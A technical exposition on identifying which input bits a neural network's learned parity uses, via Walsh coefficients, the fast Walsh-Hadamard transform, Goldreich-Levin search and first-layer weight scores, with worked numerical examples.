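# Finding which input bits a neural network's learned parity uses, from its Walsh spectrum and first-layer weights

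## Parities, masks and the Walsh expansion

A neural network that reads a string of n bits and gives a yes-or-no answer computes a Boolean function, which assigns one of two outputs to each of the 2ⁿ possible strings. Even if a trained network answers correctly on nearly every string, its accuracy alone does not show which of the n bits it uses, because a test score only counts right answers.

A parity rule outputs the XOR of a fixed selection of bits, called the mask. For example, the mask might select bits 3, 7 and 12 of a 50-bit string. The XOR is 1 if an odd number of the selected bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. An analyst can try to recover the mask from a trained network's behaviour or from the weights that connect the input bits to the first layer. The Walsh expansion, also called the Boolean Fourier expansion, breaks the behaviour down into contributions from individual parities. This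 use of "mask" comes from linear cryptanalysis, where an attacker looks for XORs of cipher bits that are slightly biased. In protected hardware, "mask" instead refers to a random value that hides a secret.

### Bits as signs

The algebra is easier with signs than with bits. Code the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. XOR then becomes multiplication: two equal bits have XOR 0, and two equal signs have product +1. For a mask S, the parity function is

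χ_S(x) = the product of xᵢ over all i in S.

The parity on a mask S equals +1 when an even number of the selected signs are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The mask {3, 7, 12} gives x₃x₇x₁₂, and the empty mask gives the constant +1. One can also write a mask as a 0/1 vector of length n with a 1 at each selected position. The XOR of the selected bits is then the dot product of the mask and the bit string, modulo 2. The degree k of a parity is the number of bits in S, and the parity is sparse if k is much smaller than n.

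The choice of signs makes no substantive difference. Coding 0 as −1 instead flips the signs of the odd-degree coefficients defined below but does not change their sizes. A network that takes raw 0s and 1s as input can be treated the same way, because relabeling the inputs does not change the function.

### The expansion

Every function f from n sign bits to the real numbers is a weighted sum of parities, in exactly one way:

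f(x) = Σ f̂(S) χ_S(x), summed over all 2ⁿ masks S.

The number f̂(S) is the Walsh coefficient of f on S. In a textbook on Boolean functions, O'Donnell (2021) builds the sum by interpolation. For a fixed input a, the product of the factors (1 + aᵢxᵢ)/2 equals 1 when x = a and 0 at every other input, because any mismatched bit makes its factor 0. Multiplying that product by f(a) and summing over all a gives a polynomial that equals f everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct bits, which are parities. The expansion is unique because the functions on n bits form a space of dimension 2ⁿ, so the 2ⁿ parities that span it must be linearly independent.

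Interpolation is a clumsy way to get one particular coefficient. The direct formula is

f̂(S) = the average of f(x) χ_S(x) over all 2ⁿ inputs

The Walsh coefficient of f on a mask S is the average of f χ_S over all inputs, which an analyst estimates from a sample of queries when n is large. The average gives the coefficient because parities are orthogonal. In the product χ_S χ_T, any bit in both masks appears squared and drops out, leaving the parity of the bits in exactly one mask. If S ≠ T, at least one bit remains, so the product is +1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. So the average of χ_S χ_T is 1 if S = T and 0 otherwise, as O'Donnell and Tan (2012) prove in a few lines in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*. Averaging f χ_S therefore removes every term of the expansion except the one on S.

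The same cancellation gives Parseval's theorem: the average of f(x)² equals the sum of the squared coefficients. If f has outputs +1 and −1, then f(x)² is always 1, so the squared coefficients sum to 1. The square of a coefficient is the energy of f on that mask. O'Donnell calls it "Fourier weight", but "energy" avoids confusion with a network's weights. Zhao (2026) also speaks of the energy of the spectrum in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. O'Donnell calls the coefficients "Fourier coefficients" and credits Golomb's 1959 work with first recognising the connection to Walsh series.

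These averages weight all 2ⁿ strings equally, and Zhao points out that orthogonality depends on that choice of distribution. Suppose every string in the training data satisfies x₁x₂x₃ = +1, as can happen when the strings are codewords of an error-correcting code. On those strings x₁x₂ and x₃ are the same function, so testing on them cannot distinguish the mask {1, 2} from the mask {3}. Uniformly random strings can, but only because some of them violate the constraint and so are unlike anything in the training data.

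### A three-bit example

For example, when n = 3, a network's output f could equal x₁x₂ on every input except (+1, +1, −1), where f is −1 instead of +1.

| x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₁x₂ | f | Does f equal x₁x₂? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | no |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | yes |
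| −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | yes |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | yes |

For the mask {1, 2}, the product of f and x₁x₂ is +1 in seven rows and −1 in one, so the coefficient is (7 − 1)/8 = 0.75. The others come quickest from the interpolation formula. The function that is 1 at the bad input and 0 elsewhere is (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)(1 − x₃)/8, and f is x₁x₂ minus twice that function. Expanding gives

f(x) = −0.25 − 0.25x₁ − 0.25x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.75x₁x₂ + 0.25x₁x₃ + 0.25x₂x₃ + 0.25x₁x₂x₃.

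The energy on {1, 2} is 0.5625, the other seven masks have 0.0625 each, and the total is 1.

A single wrong answer has changed every coefficient in the expansion. More generally, any 0/1-valued function on two or more bits that equals 1 on an odd number of inputs has no zero coefficients, which O'Donnell sets as an exercise. But the change shrinks fast as n grows. One error among 2ⁿ inputs lowers the coefficient on the true mask by 2/2ⁿ and adds plus or minus 2/2ⁿ to each of the others, which is about 0.000002 for n = 20. It is therefore useful to ask which coefficients of a trained network are large, but not which are nonzero.

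The expansion also gives the influence of each bit, which is the probability, over a random input, that flipping the bit changes the output. Flipping bit i reverses the sign of the terms that contain xᵢ and leaves the rest alone, so the output changes by twice the sum of those terms. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, the squared change is 4 where the output flips and 0 where it does not, so its average is four times the influence. By Parseval, this average is also four times the total energy of the masks that contain i, so the influence of bit i equals that total energy.

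In the example, the masks containing bit 3 are {3}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, so its influence is 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25. The table confirms this, since flipping x₃ changes f only in the first two of the eight rows. Bits 1 and 2 each have influence 0.75. In an exact parity, every bit in the mask would have influence 1 and every other bit would have influence 0. Nonzero influence is therefore weak evidence that a bit belongs to the mask, because bit 3 has some even though the parity that the network has nearly learned does not use it.

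### From agreement to coefficient

The 0.75 in the example follows from the accuracy alone. Suppose a function with outputs +1 and −1 agrees with χ_S on a fraction a of all inputs. The product f(x) χ_S(x) is +1 where they agree and −1 where they differ, so its average is a − (1 − a), and

f̂(S) = 2a − 1.

When the network and the parity agree on a = 7/8 of the inputs, the coefficient 2a − 1 is 0.75. Agreement on half the inputs gives 0. A coefficient near −1 means that the network computes the parity with its answer inverted, so it still identifies the mask. The energy in all the other masks together is 1 − (2a − 1)² = 4a(1 − a). At 99% agreement, the coefficient is 0.98 and the other masks have less than 4% of the energy.

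Another of O'Donnell's exercises shows that a function with outputs +1 and −1 has at most one coefficient larger than 1/2 in absolute value. If f agreed with both χ_S and χ_T on more than three quarters of the inputs, the two parities would agree with each other on more than half, but distinct parities agree on exactly half. The same argument covers negative coefficients, with −χ_S in place of χ_S. So if a network matches some parity on more than 75% of uniformly random strings, no other mask can match it equally well. The threshold of 1/2 cannot be lowered, because the majority of three bits has the expansion 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 0.5x₁x₂x₃, in which four masks tie at exactly 1/2 in absolute value and none can be singled out as the right one.

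The results above hold for the sign output, which is the network's +1 or −1 decision. Most networks first compute a real number, the raw output, and then take its sign. The raw output also has a Walsh expansion, but its energies sum to its mean square, which can be any nonnegative number, and the formula 2a − 1 no longer applies. For example, the raw output 5x₁x₂ has a coefficient of 5. A raw output can also have more than one large coefficient, even when its mean square is 1. For example, (x₁ + x₂)/√2 has two coefficients of about 0.71.

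### The two-layer network

The standard network for these experiments has two layers of weights. The n input signs feed m hidden units. Hidden unit j forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant bⱼ (its bias), and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function σ, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The raw output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant:

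raw output = c + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(bⱼ + Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ xᵢ).

The first-layer weights form a matrix W with m rows and n columns. Row j holds the weights coming into hidden unit j. Column i holds the weights going out from input bit i, one to each hidden unit, and it is the only route by which that bit can affect anything downstream. If the column is all zeros, the network ignores the bit and its influence is exactly 0. (Some software libraries store the matrix transposed, in which case the columns described here are rows.)

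Three ReLU units are enough to build the example function. The parity x₁x₂ equals |x₁ + x₂| − 1 on all four sign pairs, and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Two hidden units with weight rows (1, 1, 0) and (−1, −1, 0), no biases, output weights of 1 and an output constant of −1 therefore compute the parity exactly, and the column for bit 3 is zero. A third unit, with row (1, 1, −1), bias −2 and output weight −2, is active only at (+1, +1, −1), where it changes the output from +1 to −1. With this unit added, the column for bit 3 is (0, 0, −1), while the columns for bits 1 and 2 are both (1, −1, 1). In this small example, at least, bit 3 has both the smallest column norm and the lowest influence.

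### Why parity is the usual test case

A partly correct guess at a parity's mask predicts the label no better than chance. If the mask is {3, 7, 12} and the guess contains only bits 3 and 7, the parity x₃x₇ agrees with the label on exactly half of all inputs, because for any setting of those two bits, bit 12 is equally likely to be +1 or −1. By orthogonality, a guess with one extra bit also agrees on exactly half. More generally, any function that ignores a mask bit has zero correlation with the label, since its Walsh expansion contains no mask with that bit. With the majority of three bits, by contrast, a single bit already matches the label on 75% of inputs, and a learner can improve from there.

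Although there are few clues to the mask, a small number of random labelled examples contains enough information to identify it. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600 possible masks, and each wrong one has a one in two chance of fitting each example. After 30 examples, the expected number of wrong masks left is about 0.00002. The hard part is the search. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) calls sparse parity "statistically easy but computationally hard". This needs a qualification, because if the labels are free of errors, each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown mask, and ordinary elimination solves the system from slightly more than n examples. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network's weights using averages over examples, and Zhao describes high-degree parities as almost undetectable by algorithms that use only coarse averages.

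Networks can still learn sparse parities. Barak et al. find that a variety of architectures do so, with accuracy that jumps abruptly. On small instances, the number of iterations before the jump grows roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the known lower bound for methods that work from averages. Parity is also convenient for testing a method of reading masks because the right answer is known in advance. An exactly learned parity has a coefficient of 1 on its mask and 0 on the other 2ⁿ − 1 masks.

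## Measuring the Walsh coefficients of a trained network

An analyst who can query a trained network, meaning run it on inputs they choose, can measure its Walsh coefficients without looking inside it. If the network has n input bits and n is at most about 28, the analyst can query every input and compute all 2ⁿ coefficients exactly. With more bits, they have to estimate coefficients from a sample of inputs. If there are also too many masks to list, they need a search that finds the large coefficients without checking every mask.

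### Querying every input

There are 2ⁿ coefficients, each an average over 2ⁿ inputs, so the direct formula would take about a trillion multiplications at n = 20. The fast Walsh-Hadamard transform avoids most of this work by reusing the partial sums that different masks share.

The transform starts with a list of the network's outputs, ordered by their input strings read as binary numbers. For one bit at a time, it pairs the entries whose positions differ only in that bit and replaces each pair (a, b) with (a + b, a − b), an operation called a butterfly. The sum a + b is used for masks without the bit, because their parities have the same sign on both inputs, and the difference a − b is used for masks with the bit, because their parities change sign. After one pass for each bit, each entry divided by 2ⁿ is a Walsh coefficient, and its position in the list, written in binary, is its mask.

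For example, the three-bit network from the previous section, which computes x₁x₂ with one wrong answer, goes through these stages:

| Position | Output | After bit 3 | After bit 2 | After bit 1 | Divided by 8 | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −0.25 | empty |
| 001 | −1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | {3} |
| 010 | −1 | −2 | 2 | −2 | −0.25 | {2} |
| 011 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | {2, 3} |
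| 100 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −2 | −0.25 | {1} |
| 101 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | {1, 3} |
| 110 | 1 | 2 | −4 | 6 | 0.75 | {1, 2} |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.25 | {1, 2, 3} |

The last numbers agree with the expansion obtained earlier by interpolation.

Each pass takes 2ⁿ additions or subtractions, so the whole transform takes n2ⁿ. For n = 20, that means 1,048,576 queries and about 21 million additions. Pavlov (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, timed the transform on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, and it took 1.8 milliseconds for n = 20 and 185 milliseconds for n = 28. Running the network on all the inputs will usually take longer. The method becomes impractical for large n because every extra bit doubles both the queries and the memory. At n = 40, the list of outputs alone would fill about 4.4 terabytes at four bytes per number.

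Papers scale Walsh coefficients differently, which matters when borrowing a threshold from one of them. *A Scalable Walsh-Hadamard Regularizer to Overcome the Low-degree Spectral Bias* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2023) computes exact spectra for networks with 10 input bits but divides the sums by √(2ⁿ) instead of 2ⁿ, so its coefficients are 32 times as large as the ones defined here.

### Estimating coefficients from a sample

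The coefficient on a single mask S is estimated by multiplying the network's output by χ_S(x) for each of m uniformly random inputs x and averaging the products. For the sign output, each product is +1 or −1, and its expected value is f̂(S). Hoeffding's inequality bounds the chance that the average is far from this value.

To see where the bound comes from, let D be one product minus its mean. D has mean 0 and stays within an interval of length 2. For any such variable and any number t, the average of e^(tD) is at most e^(t²/2). Averages of independent factors multiply, so for a sum of m independent copies the bound is e^(mt²/2). If the sum is at least mε, for some t > 0, then e^(t·sum) is at least e^(tmε), and by Markov's inequality this has probability at most e^(mt²/2 − tmε). The best choice is t = ε, which gives e^(−mε²/2). Errors in the other direction double it. Setting 2e^(−mε²/2)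 equal to an acceptable failure probability δ gives

m = 2 ln(2/δ)/ε².

For an error of at most ε = 0.1 with failure probability δ = 0.01, this comes to about 1,060 queries. The number of input bits does not appear in the formula, so the count is the same for 50 bits as for 5,000. Halving the error quadruples the count, but reducing δ to 0.0001 with ε still at 0.1 raises it only to about 1,980. An analyst who already has one mask in mind, such as one that the first-layer weights suggest, needs only this estimate.

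We can use the same queries to estimate the coefficient of every mask, because only the parity in the product changes. O'Donnell sets it as an exercise to show that a single batch is enough. But testing many masks takes more care, because some estimates will be large by chance. After 1,060 queries, the estimate for a mask with a true coefficient of zero has a standard deviation of about 0.03 and falls beyond ±0.1 about once in 900 times. There are 19,600 three-bit masks of 50 bits, so we should expect about 22 false alarms.

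The usual correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. The chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the individual chances (the union bound), so it stays below δ. Testing all 19,600 masks then requires 2 ln(2 × 19,600/0.01)/0.1², or about 3,040 queries, less than three times the number needed to test one mask.

The number of queries needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidate masks. About 4,400 queries are enough for all of the roughly 18 million masks with at most six of the 50 bits. By the same formula, about 8,000 would be enough for all 2⁵⁰ masks, but testing them all is infeasible because it would require computing about 10¹⁵ averages.

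A list that stops at a given degree also fails completely when the true mask is larger. Pavlov ran several estimators on a parity of four out of 16 bits but let them consider only masks of up to three bits. All of them ended with an accuracy of about 48%, which is chance. This is what orthogonality predicts, since every coefficient on the list was zero. (With 16 bits there are only 65,536 inputs, so the exact transform would have found the mask in well under a second.)

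### Searching without a list

There is a shortcut if the network agrees with χ_S on more than 75% of inputs. It compares the network's outputs on a random input and on the same input with bit i flipped. Each output differs from χ_S less than a quarter of the time, so both match it more than half the time. When both match, the output changes if and only if i is in S, so a majority vote over repeated trials determines whether S contains i.

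If the network agrees with the parity on 90% of inputs, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 48 random starting strings with 51 queries each, or about 2,450 queries, are enough to determine which of the 50 bits are in the mask, with a total failure probability of 1%. The number of queries doesn't depend on the size of the mask. In *Lecture 18*, Rubinfeld and Peng (2026) mention a self-correcting procedure for coefficients above 3/4 before they turn to the general case.

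The vote can fail when agreement is lower. Rubinfeld and Lou (2026), in *Lecture 17*, give a useful example, a function that outputs +1 when x₁ = +1 and the product of all n bits when x₁ = −1. Its expansion is

f(x) = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂x₃⋯xₙ + 0.5x₁x₂⋯xₙ.

Flipping any bit changes the output on exactly half of all inputs, so the vote is equally likely to go either way for every bit. For n = 50, one of the four masks has 49 bits and another has 50, so a list of small masks would omit both.

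The Goldreich-Levin algorithm handles such cases. Goldreich and Levin published the idea in 1989 for use in cryptography, and Kushilevitz and Mansour adapted it to learning functions in 1991, so it is also called the Kushilevitz-Mansour algorithm. Given a threshold τ, it returns a list that, with high probability, contains every mask whose coefficient has absolute value at least τ and no mask whose coefficient has absolute value below τ/2.

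The algorithm decides on one input bit at a time. After k bits, a bucket consists of all masks that agree on the first k bits. If A is the set of those bits that the masks include, the energy of the bucket is

W(k, A) = Σ f̂(A ∪ T)², summed over all subsets T of {k+1, …, n}.

This sum can have an astronomical number of terms, but it is also equal to a simple average. Write an input as (y, z), where y holds the first k bits and z the rest. Fix z and average f(y, z)χ_A(y) over y. By orthogonality, only the masks in the bucket survive, and what remains is the sum of f̂(A ∪ T)χ_T(z) over all T. Squaring this and averaging over z gives the energy, by Parseval's theorem. Since the square of an average equals the product of two independent averages,

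W(k, A) = the average of f(y, z) χ_A(y) f(y′, z) χ_A(y′)

over random z and two independent random choices y and y′. Each sample of this average costs two queries, on inputs with the same last n − k bits. The search then goes as follows.

1. Put all 2ⁿ masks in one bucket.
2. Split every remaining bucket in two, according to whether its masks include the next bit.
3. Estimate the energy of each half and discard it if the energy is too low.
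4. After the last bit, each bucket contains a single mask. Estimate its coefficient directly and drop it if it is small.

On the three-bit example with τ = 0.6, a bucket needs an energy of at least τ² = 0.36 to stay. With exact energies the search tree is:

| Bit decided | Bucket | Energy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | without bit 1: empty, {2}, {3}, {2, 3} | 0.25 | discard |
| 1 | with bit 1: {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3} | 0.75 | split |
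| 2 | without bit 2: {1}, {1, 3} | 0.125 | discard |
| 2 | with bit 2: {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} | 0.625 | split |
| 3 | with bit 3: {1, 2, 3} | 0.0625 | discard |
| 3 | without bit 3: {1, 2} | 0.5625 | return |

Averaging f x₁ over x₁ gives 1, 0, −1 and −1 for the four settings of (x₂, x₃). The mean of their squares is 3/4, which confirms the 0.75. This is also the influence of bit 1, since the bucket contains every mask with bit 1.

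Using six weighings for eight masks saves little, but the saving becomes very large with more bits because few buckets can have much energy. For a function with outputs +1 and −1, the masks' energies sum to 1, so at most 1/τ² masks can have a coefficient of τ or more. Rubinfeld and Lou apply the same argument to buckets. The buckets at each level divide up all the masks, so their energies also sum to 1, and at most 1/τ² buckets can have an energy of τ² or more. The two-branch function above meets this bound exactly at τ = 0.5, because four buckets have an energy of 0.25 each from the second bit onwards.

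Because the energies are estimates, O'Donnell discards a bucket only if its estimate is at most τ²/2, and requires estimates accurate to within τ²/4. Every bucket that contains a heavy coefficient then survives, every surviving bucket has an energy of at least τ²/4, and the search needs at most 8n/τ² weighings. In *A Near-Optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin Algorithm*, Briët and Castro-Silva (2025) state that the number of queries for finding a nearly best-matching parity is n log n times a polynomial in 1/ε, where ε is the allowed shortfall.

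That polynomial matters a great deal in practice. Devroye, Mulgund and colleagues know of no work that calculates explicit constants (*Interpreting Training Aspects of Deep-Learned Error-Correcting Codes*, 2023), but combining O'Donnell's proof with the Hoeffding count gives a rough estimate of the number of queries. The outputs in the energy formula do not depend on A, so all the buckets at a level can share one batch of queries. For n = 50, τ = 0.5 and a total failure probability of 1%, each level then needs about 13,000 queries and the whole search about 650,000. For τ = 0.1, the total is about 510 million. If there is good reason to expect a mask of at most six bits, checking all 18 million such masks takes far fewer queries.

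Real searches can need far fewer queries than the worst case. Devroye and colleagues ran the algorithm on a trained encoder with 100 input bits, without telling it which few bits mattered. For an output that was an exact parity, 25 queries per estimate were enough. An output with a largest coefficient of −0.81 took 200, and one with four coefficients of about 0.5 in absolute value took 800. However, these are the smallest numbers that gave the right answer, which the researchers could recognise from earlier work on the same encoder. They chose τ by a heuristic and call a principled choice an open question. An analyst who does not know the answer should use more queries and check that a second run returns the same list.

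Pavlov also reports results for a method labelled "Goldreich-Levin", which did worse than plain sampling on two of three test functions. This method has no bucket splitting, which Pavlov lists as future work, so its scores are not evidence about the algorithm described here.

Hashing is another way to avoid listing the network's outputs on all 2ⁿ inputs. Gorji and colleagues choose a random 0/1 matrix σ with n rows and b columns and query the network only on the 2ᵇ inputs σu (modulo 2), for all b-bit strings u. The Walsh transform of these outputs, divided by 2ᵇ, gives 2ᵇ numbers, each the sum of the coefficients of all masks S that share the same value of σᵀS. They use these sums to penalise complicated spectra during training, and they point out that recovering the exact masks takes further steps, which usually require a lot of computation.

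If a single coefficient dominates, its mask is easy to find. The position of the largest sum gives b linear equations modulo 2 in the bits of the mask. With n = 50 and b = 10, six random matrices give 60 equations from about 6,100 queries, which is almost always enough to solve for the mask. If several coefficients have similar sizes, one has to work out which peaks come from the same mask, and coefficients with opposite signs can cancel when they fall into the same sum.

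### Why chosen queries make the problem easy

Both the bucket formula and the flipping test use pairs of inputs that share many bits. Random examples almost never come in such pairs. For example, two random 50-bit strings have the same last 40 bits with probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

Without chosen queries, recovering a large mask from noisy data is a well-known hard problem called learning parity with noise. Elimination solves the noiseless version, but it adds equations together, so label errors accumulate. If each label is wrong with probability 0.1, the XOR of 25 labels is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8²⁵)/2, or about 49.8%, and so contains almost no information. Rubinfeld and Peng write that nobody currently knows how to find heavy coefficients efficiently from uniform samples alone. For sparse masks, one can still check every candidate, but the work grows roughly as n to the power k.

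A trained network that agrees with a parity on 90% of inputs is also a noisy source of labels, but the analyst can choose its inputs. They can therefore recover a mask from the network in seconds even when finding it in the training data would be infeasible. The network's errors do not need to be random or independent, since the Goldreich-Levin guarantee holds for every function. The same applies to a neural distinguisher for a cipher, provided that one can run it on arbitrary inputs and does not just have a stored log of inputs and outputs.

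### Raw output, probability or sign

Besides its raw output and sign output, a classifier usually gives a probability, which is above one half when it predicts label 1. An analyst can expand any of the three in parities, and the resulting coefficients can differ a lot.

A coefficient computed from a network's sign output measures how often the network is right, while one computed from its probabilities also reflects how confident it is. Suppose a network gives the label 1 a probability of 0.6 when the parity bit is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0. Its decisions are always right, so the sign output has a coefficient of 1 on the mask. The probability p, rescaled to 1 − 2p so that it lies between −1 and +1, has a coefficient of only 0.2.

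Taking the sign of a network's output can hide a parity or create one. The raw output 3 + 0.1x₁x₂ is always positive, so its sign is always +1 and has a coefficient of zero on {1, 2}, even though the network has learned a small x₁x₂ term. The raw output x₁ + x₂ + x₃ contains only single bits, but its sign is the majority function, which has a coefficient of −0.5 on {1, 2, 3}. The sign is the right output to measure if the question is how the network classifies inputs. If its classifications are not yet much better than chance, the raw output is worth measuring too.

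The sampling counts above assume values between −1 and +1. O'Donnell leaves the extension of Goldreich-Levin to real outputs in this range as an exercise, and Briët and Castro-Silva state their version for such functions, so probabilities rescaled to this range cause no difficulty. Raw outputs are harder to handle because they have no fixed range. If they lie between −B and B, the Hoeffding count for the same absolute error grows by a factor of B². Dividing the raw output by its root mean square is a sensible first step because its energies then sum to 1 and can be compared with those of the sign output, but the number of queries needed still depends on the range.

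### Which inputs to average over

For a network trained on uniformly random strings, the analyst should estimate the coefficients on fresh random strings rather than reuse the training set. If a network has memorised 1,000 training strings and guesses on everything else, averaging over those 1,000 would give a coefficient of 1 for the parity, because the network reproduces their labels. On fresh strings, the coefficient would be close to 0.

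The choice is harder if the network receives only some of the 2ⁿ strings in normal use. Uniform queries then mostly use inputs it wasn't trained to handle, and its outputs there may be meaningless. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) address this problem in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*. Their inputs are usually the on/off states of the neurons in one layer, and the function is the rest of the network up to one output score. Many combinations of neuron states never occur, so the paper defines the function to be 0 on those and leaves it unchanged on the rest. Its coefficient on S is then the sum of f(x)χ_S(x) over the inputs that occur, divided by 2ⁿ.

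This is the same as averaging over natural inputs only, up to a constant factor. That factor can be tiny, so τ has to shrink with it. The authors argue that the usual sampling guarantees still hold. But the bucket formula needs pairs of inputs with the same last n − k bits, and there may be very few such pairs if natural inputs are sparse among the 2ⁿ strings.

Setting the output to 0 on inputs that don't occur does not restore orthogonality on the natural inputs. Reing and colleagues illustrate this with five bits, of which only four combinations occur. The first two bits take all four pairs of signs, x₃ and x₄ both equal x₁x₂, and x₅ is always +1. The output f is x₁x₂ on these four inputs and 0 everywhere else. Eight masks, from {3} up to {1, 2, 3, 4, 5}, have the same coefficient, 4/32 = 0.125, so the five-bit mask looks as important as the single bit. The other 24 masks have a coefficient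 of 0.

To avoid reporting such masks, they add a filter to the Goldreich-Levin search. Before the search adds a bit to a set, the filter checks whether, on natural inputs, that bit is strongly correlated with some parity of the bits already in the set. If so, the filter leaves the bit out and records the redundancy.

One test used a four-bit function with known influences and measured the error in the method's importance scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0 for a trained network, and it stayed at 0 when a fifth input that was always +1 was added. All the standard attribution methods compared gave that input some importance. With 96 random irrelevant inputs added, the error was 0.04 using 1,000 samples per estimate and 0.19 using 50. With 50 samples, the method reliably detected only the largest coefficients, such as one of 5/8.

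However, the filter's preference for small sets is a convention. As with the codewords in the previous section, natural inputs alone cannot distinguish a network that reads bit 3 from one that multiplies bits 1 and 2, and the filter may return {3} for both. Uniform queries are therefore still useful for finding out which bits the network uses, but a mask that appears only on unnatural inputs is weak evidence about how the network normally operates.

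### What counts as a peak

Sampling error makes coefficients that are truly zero look nonzero. If N masks have true coefficients of zero, the largest of their estimates from m queries will typically be around √(2 ln(N)/m) in absolute value. For 19,600 masks and 3,040 queries this is 0.08, so a largest estimate of 0.09 is little evidence of a nonzero coefficient. The largest of many estimates also tends to be too large in absolute value, so it is best to estimate that coefficient again with a fresh batch of queries. This batch only needs as many queries as it takes to estimate a single mask's coefficient.

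An exact transform has no sampling noise, but even a random function has small nonzero coefficients. For a function of 20 bits, their magnitudes are about 2⁻¹⁰, or 0.001, and the largest of the million is near 0.005. An exact coefficient of 0.05 is therefore far too large to come from a random function.

A large coefficient may still have nothing to do with training, because an untrained network is not a random function. Devroye and colleagues found that before training, the largest coefficients of their encoders were almost always on single bits. Comparing the trained network's coefficients with those at initialisation is an easy way to catch this. The threshold for a peak should also be lower than the coefficient of a perfect parity, since a network trained on noisy labels may have a smaller peak on the right mask.

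Pavlov counts XOR as learned when more than 90% of the energy is on the parity of the two inputs. The model has the parities built in as fixed features, which for two bits a and b are 1, a, b and ab, and training only chooses a weight for each. The output is the sign of the weighted sum, and the final weights are all −1, 0 or +1. After about 3,000 training steps, all the energy was on ab. An ordinary network has to build the product out of its hidden units instead, and no single weight in it corresponds to a mask.

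Pavlov's energy is also calculated from the learned weights, so it can differ from the energy of the function the model computes. For example, suppose the weights before rounding are 0 for the constant, 1 for a, 1 for b and 3 for ab. The sign of a + b + 3ab equals ab on all four inputs, so the function is exactly XOR and its Walsh coefficient on {a, b} is 1. But ab accounts for only 9/11, or 82%, of the sum of the squared weights, so the model would fail the test.

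Applying the same 90% figure to the Walsh energies of an ordinary network's sign output requires a coefficient of at least √0.9, or about 0.95, in absolute value, which means the output agrees with the parity (or its negation) on at least 97.4% of inputs. This is a reasonable test of whether the network has learned the rule almost completely, but it is much too strict a test of whether the mask is identifiable, since agreement above 75% is enough for that.

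## Reading the mask from first-layer weights

An analyst can guess the mask from a network's weights without running the network. A column of zeros in the first-layer matrix W would rule out the corresponding bit, but trained networks almost never have columns that are exactly zero, because training usually doesn't fully remove the random initial weights. The analyst therefore computes a support score for each bit, which should be large for mask bits and small for the rest, and then chooses a threshold to separate them.

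### Four support scores

The simplest score is the column norm, the square root of Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ². Its weakness is that it depends on how each unit is scaled. If we multiply a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the network computes the same function, but the weights that the unit contributes to the column norms are ten times larger.

Weighting each entry by the unit's outgoing weight vⱼ removes this problem. The output-weighted column norm is the square root of Σⱼ (vⱼWⱼᵢ)², and rescaling a unit does not change it.

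A third score is the movement from initialisation, the norm of the change in column i since training began. Weights that were large by chance at the start don't inflate this score, but computing it requires a saved copy of the initial weights. Barak and colleagues track training progress with a one-number version, the largest change in any weight.

In the fourth method, the analyst lists the k inputs with the largest absolute weights for each hidden unit, then counts how often each bit appears across the lists. Column norms combine all the units, so the lists are more useful if different units depend on different masks, as can happen in a network with several outputs.

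For example, take a network with five input bits, three ReLU units without biases, and an output constant of −2:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Outgoing weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0.1 | −2.0 | 0.2 | −2.0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The network's sign output equals x₂x₄ on all 32 inputs, so the mask is {2, 4}. Suppose the three rows started training at (0.3, 0.4, −0.2, 0.5, 0.2), (−0.1, −0.5, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1) and (2.9, 0.2, −0.1, 0.2, 0.3). Then unit 3 has hardly moved, and its large weight on bit 1 comes from its initialization.

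### Where to cut

If the analyst knows the size k of the mask, the natural rule is to take the k bits with the highest scores. If not, they can sort the scores and cut at the largest gap between neighbours. On the example, the two rules give:

| Score | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 | Bit 5 | Top two | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column norm | 3.01 | 2.84 | 0.30 | 2.83 | 0.46 | {1, 2} | {1, 2, 4} |
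| Output-weighted norm | 0.37 | 2.83 | 0.22 | 2.83 | 0.23 | {2, 4} | {2, 4} |
| Movement | 0.24 | 2.20 | 0.37 | 2.27 | 0.33 | {2, 4} | {2, 4} |
| Appearances in unit lists | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | {2, 4} | tie |

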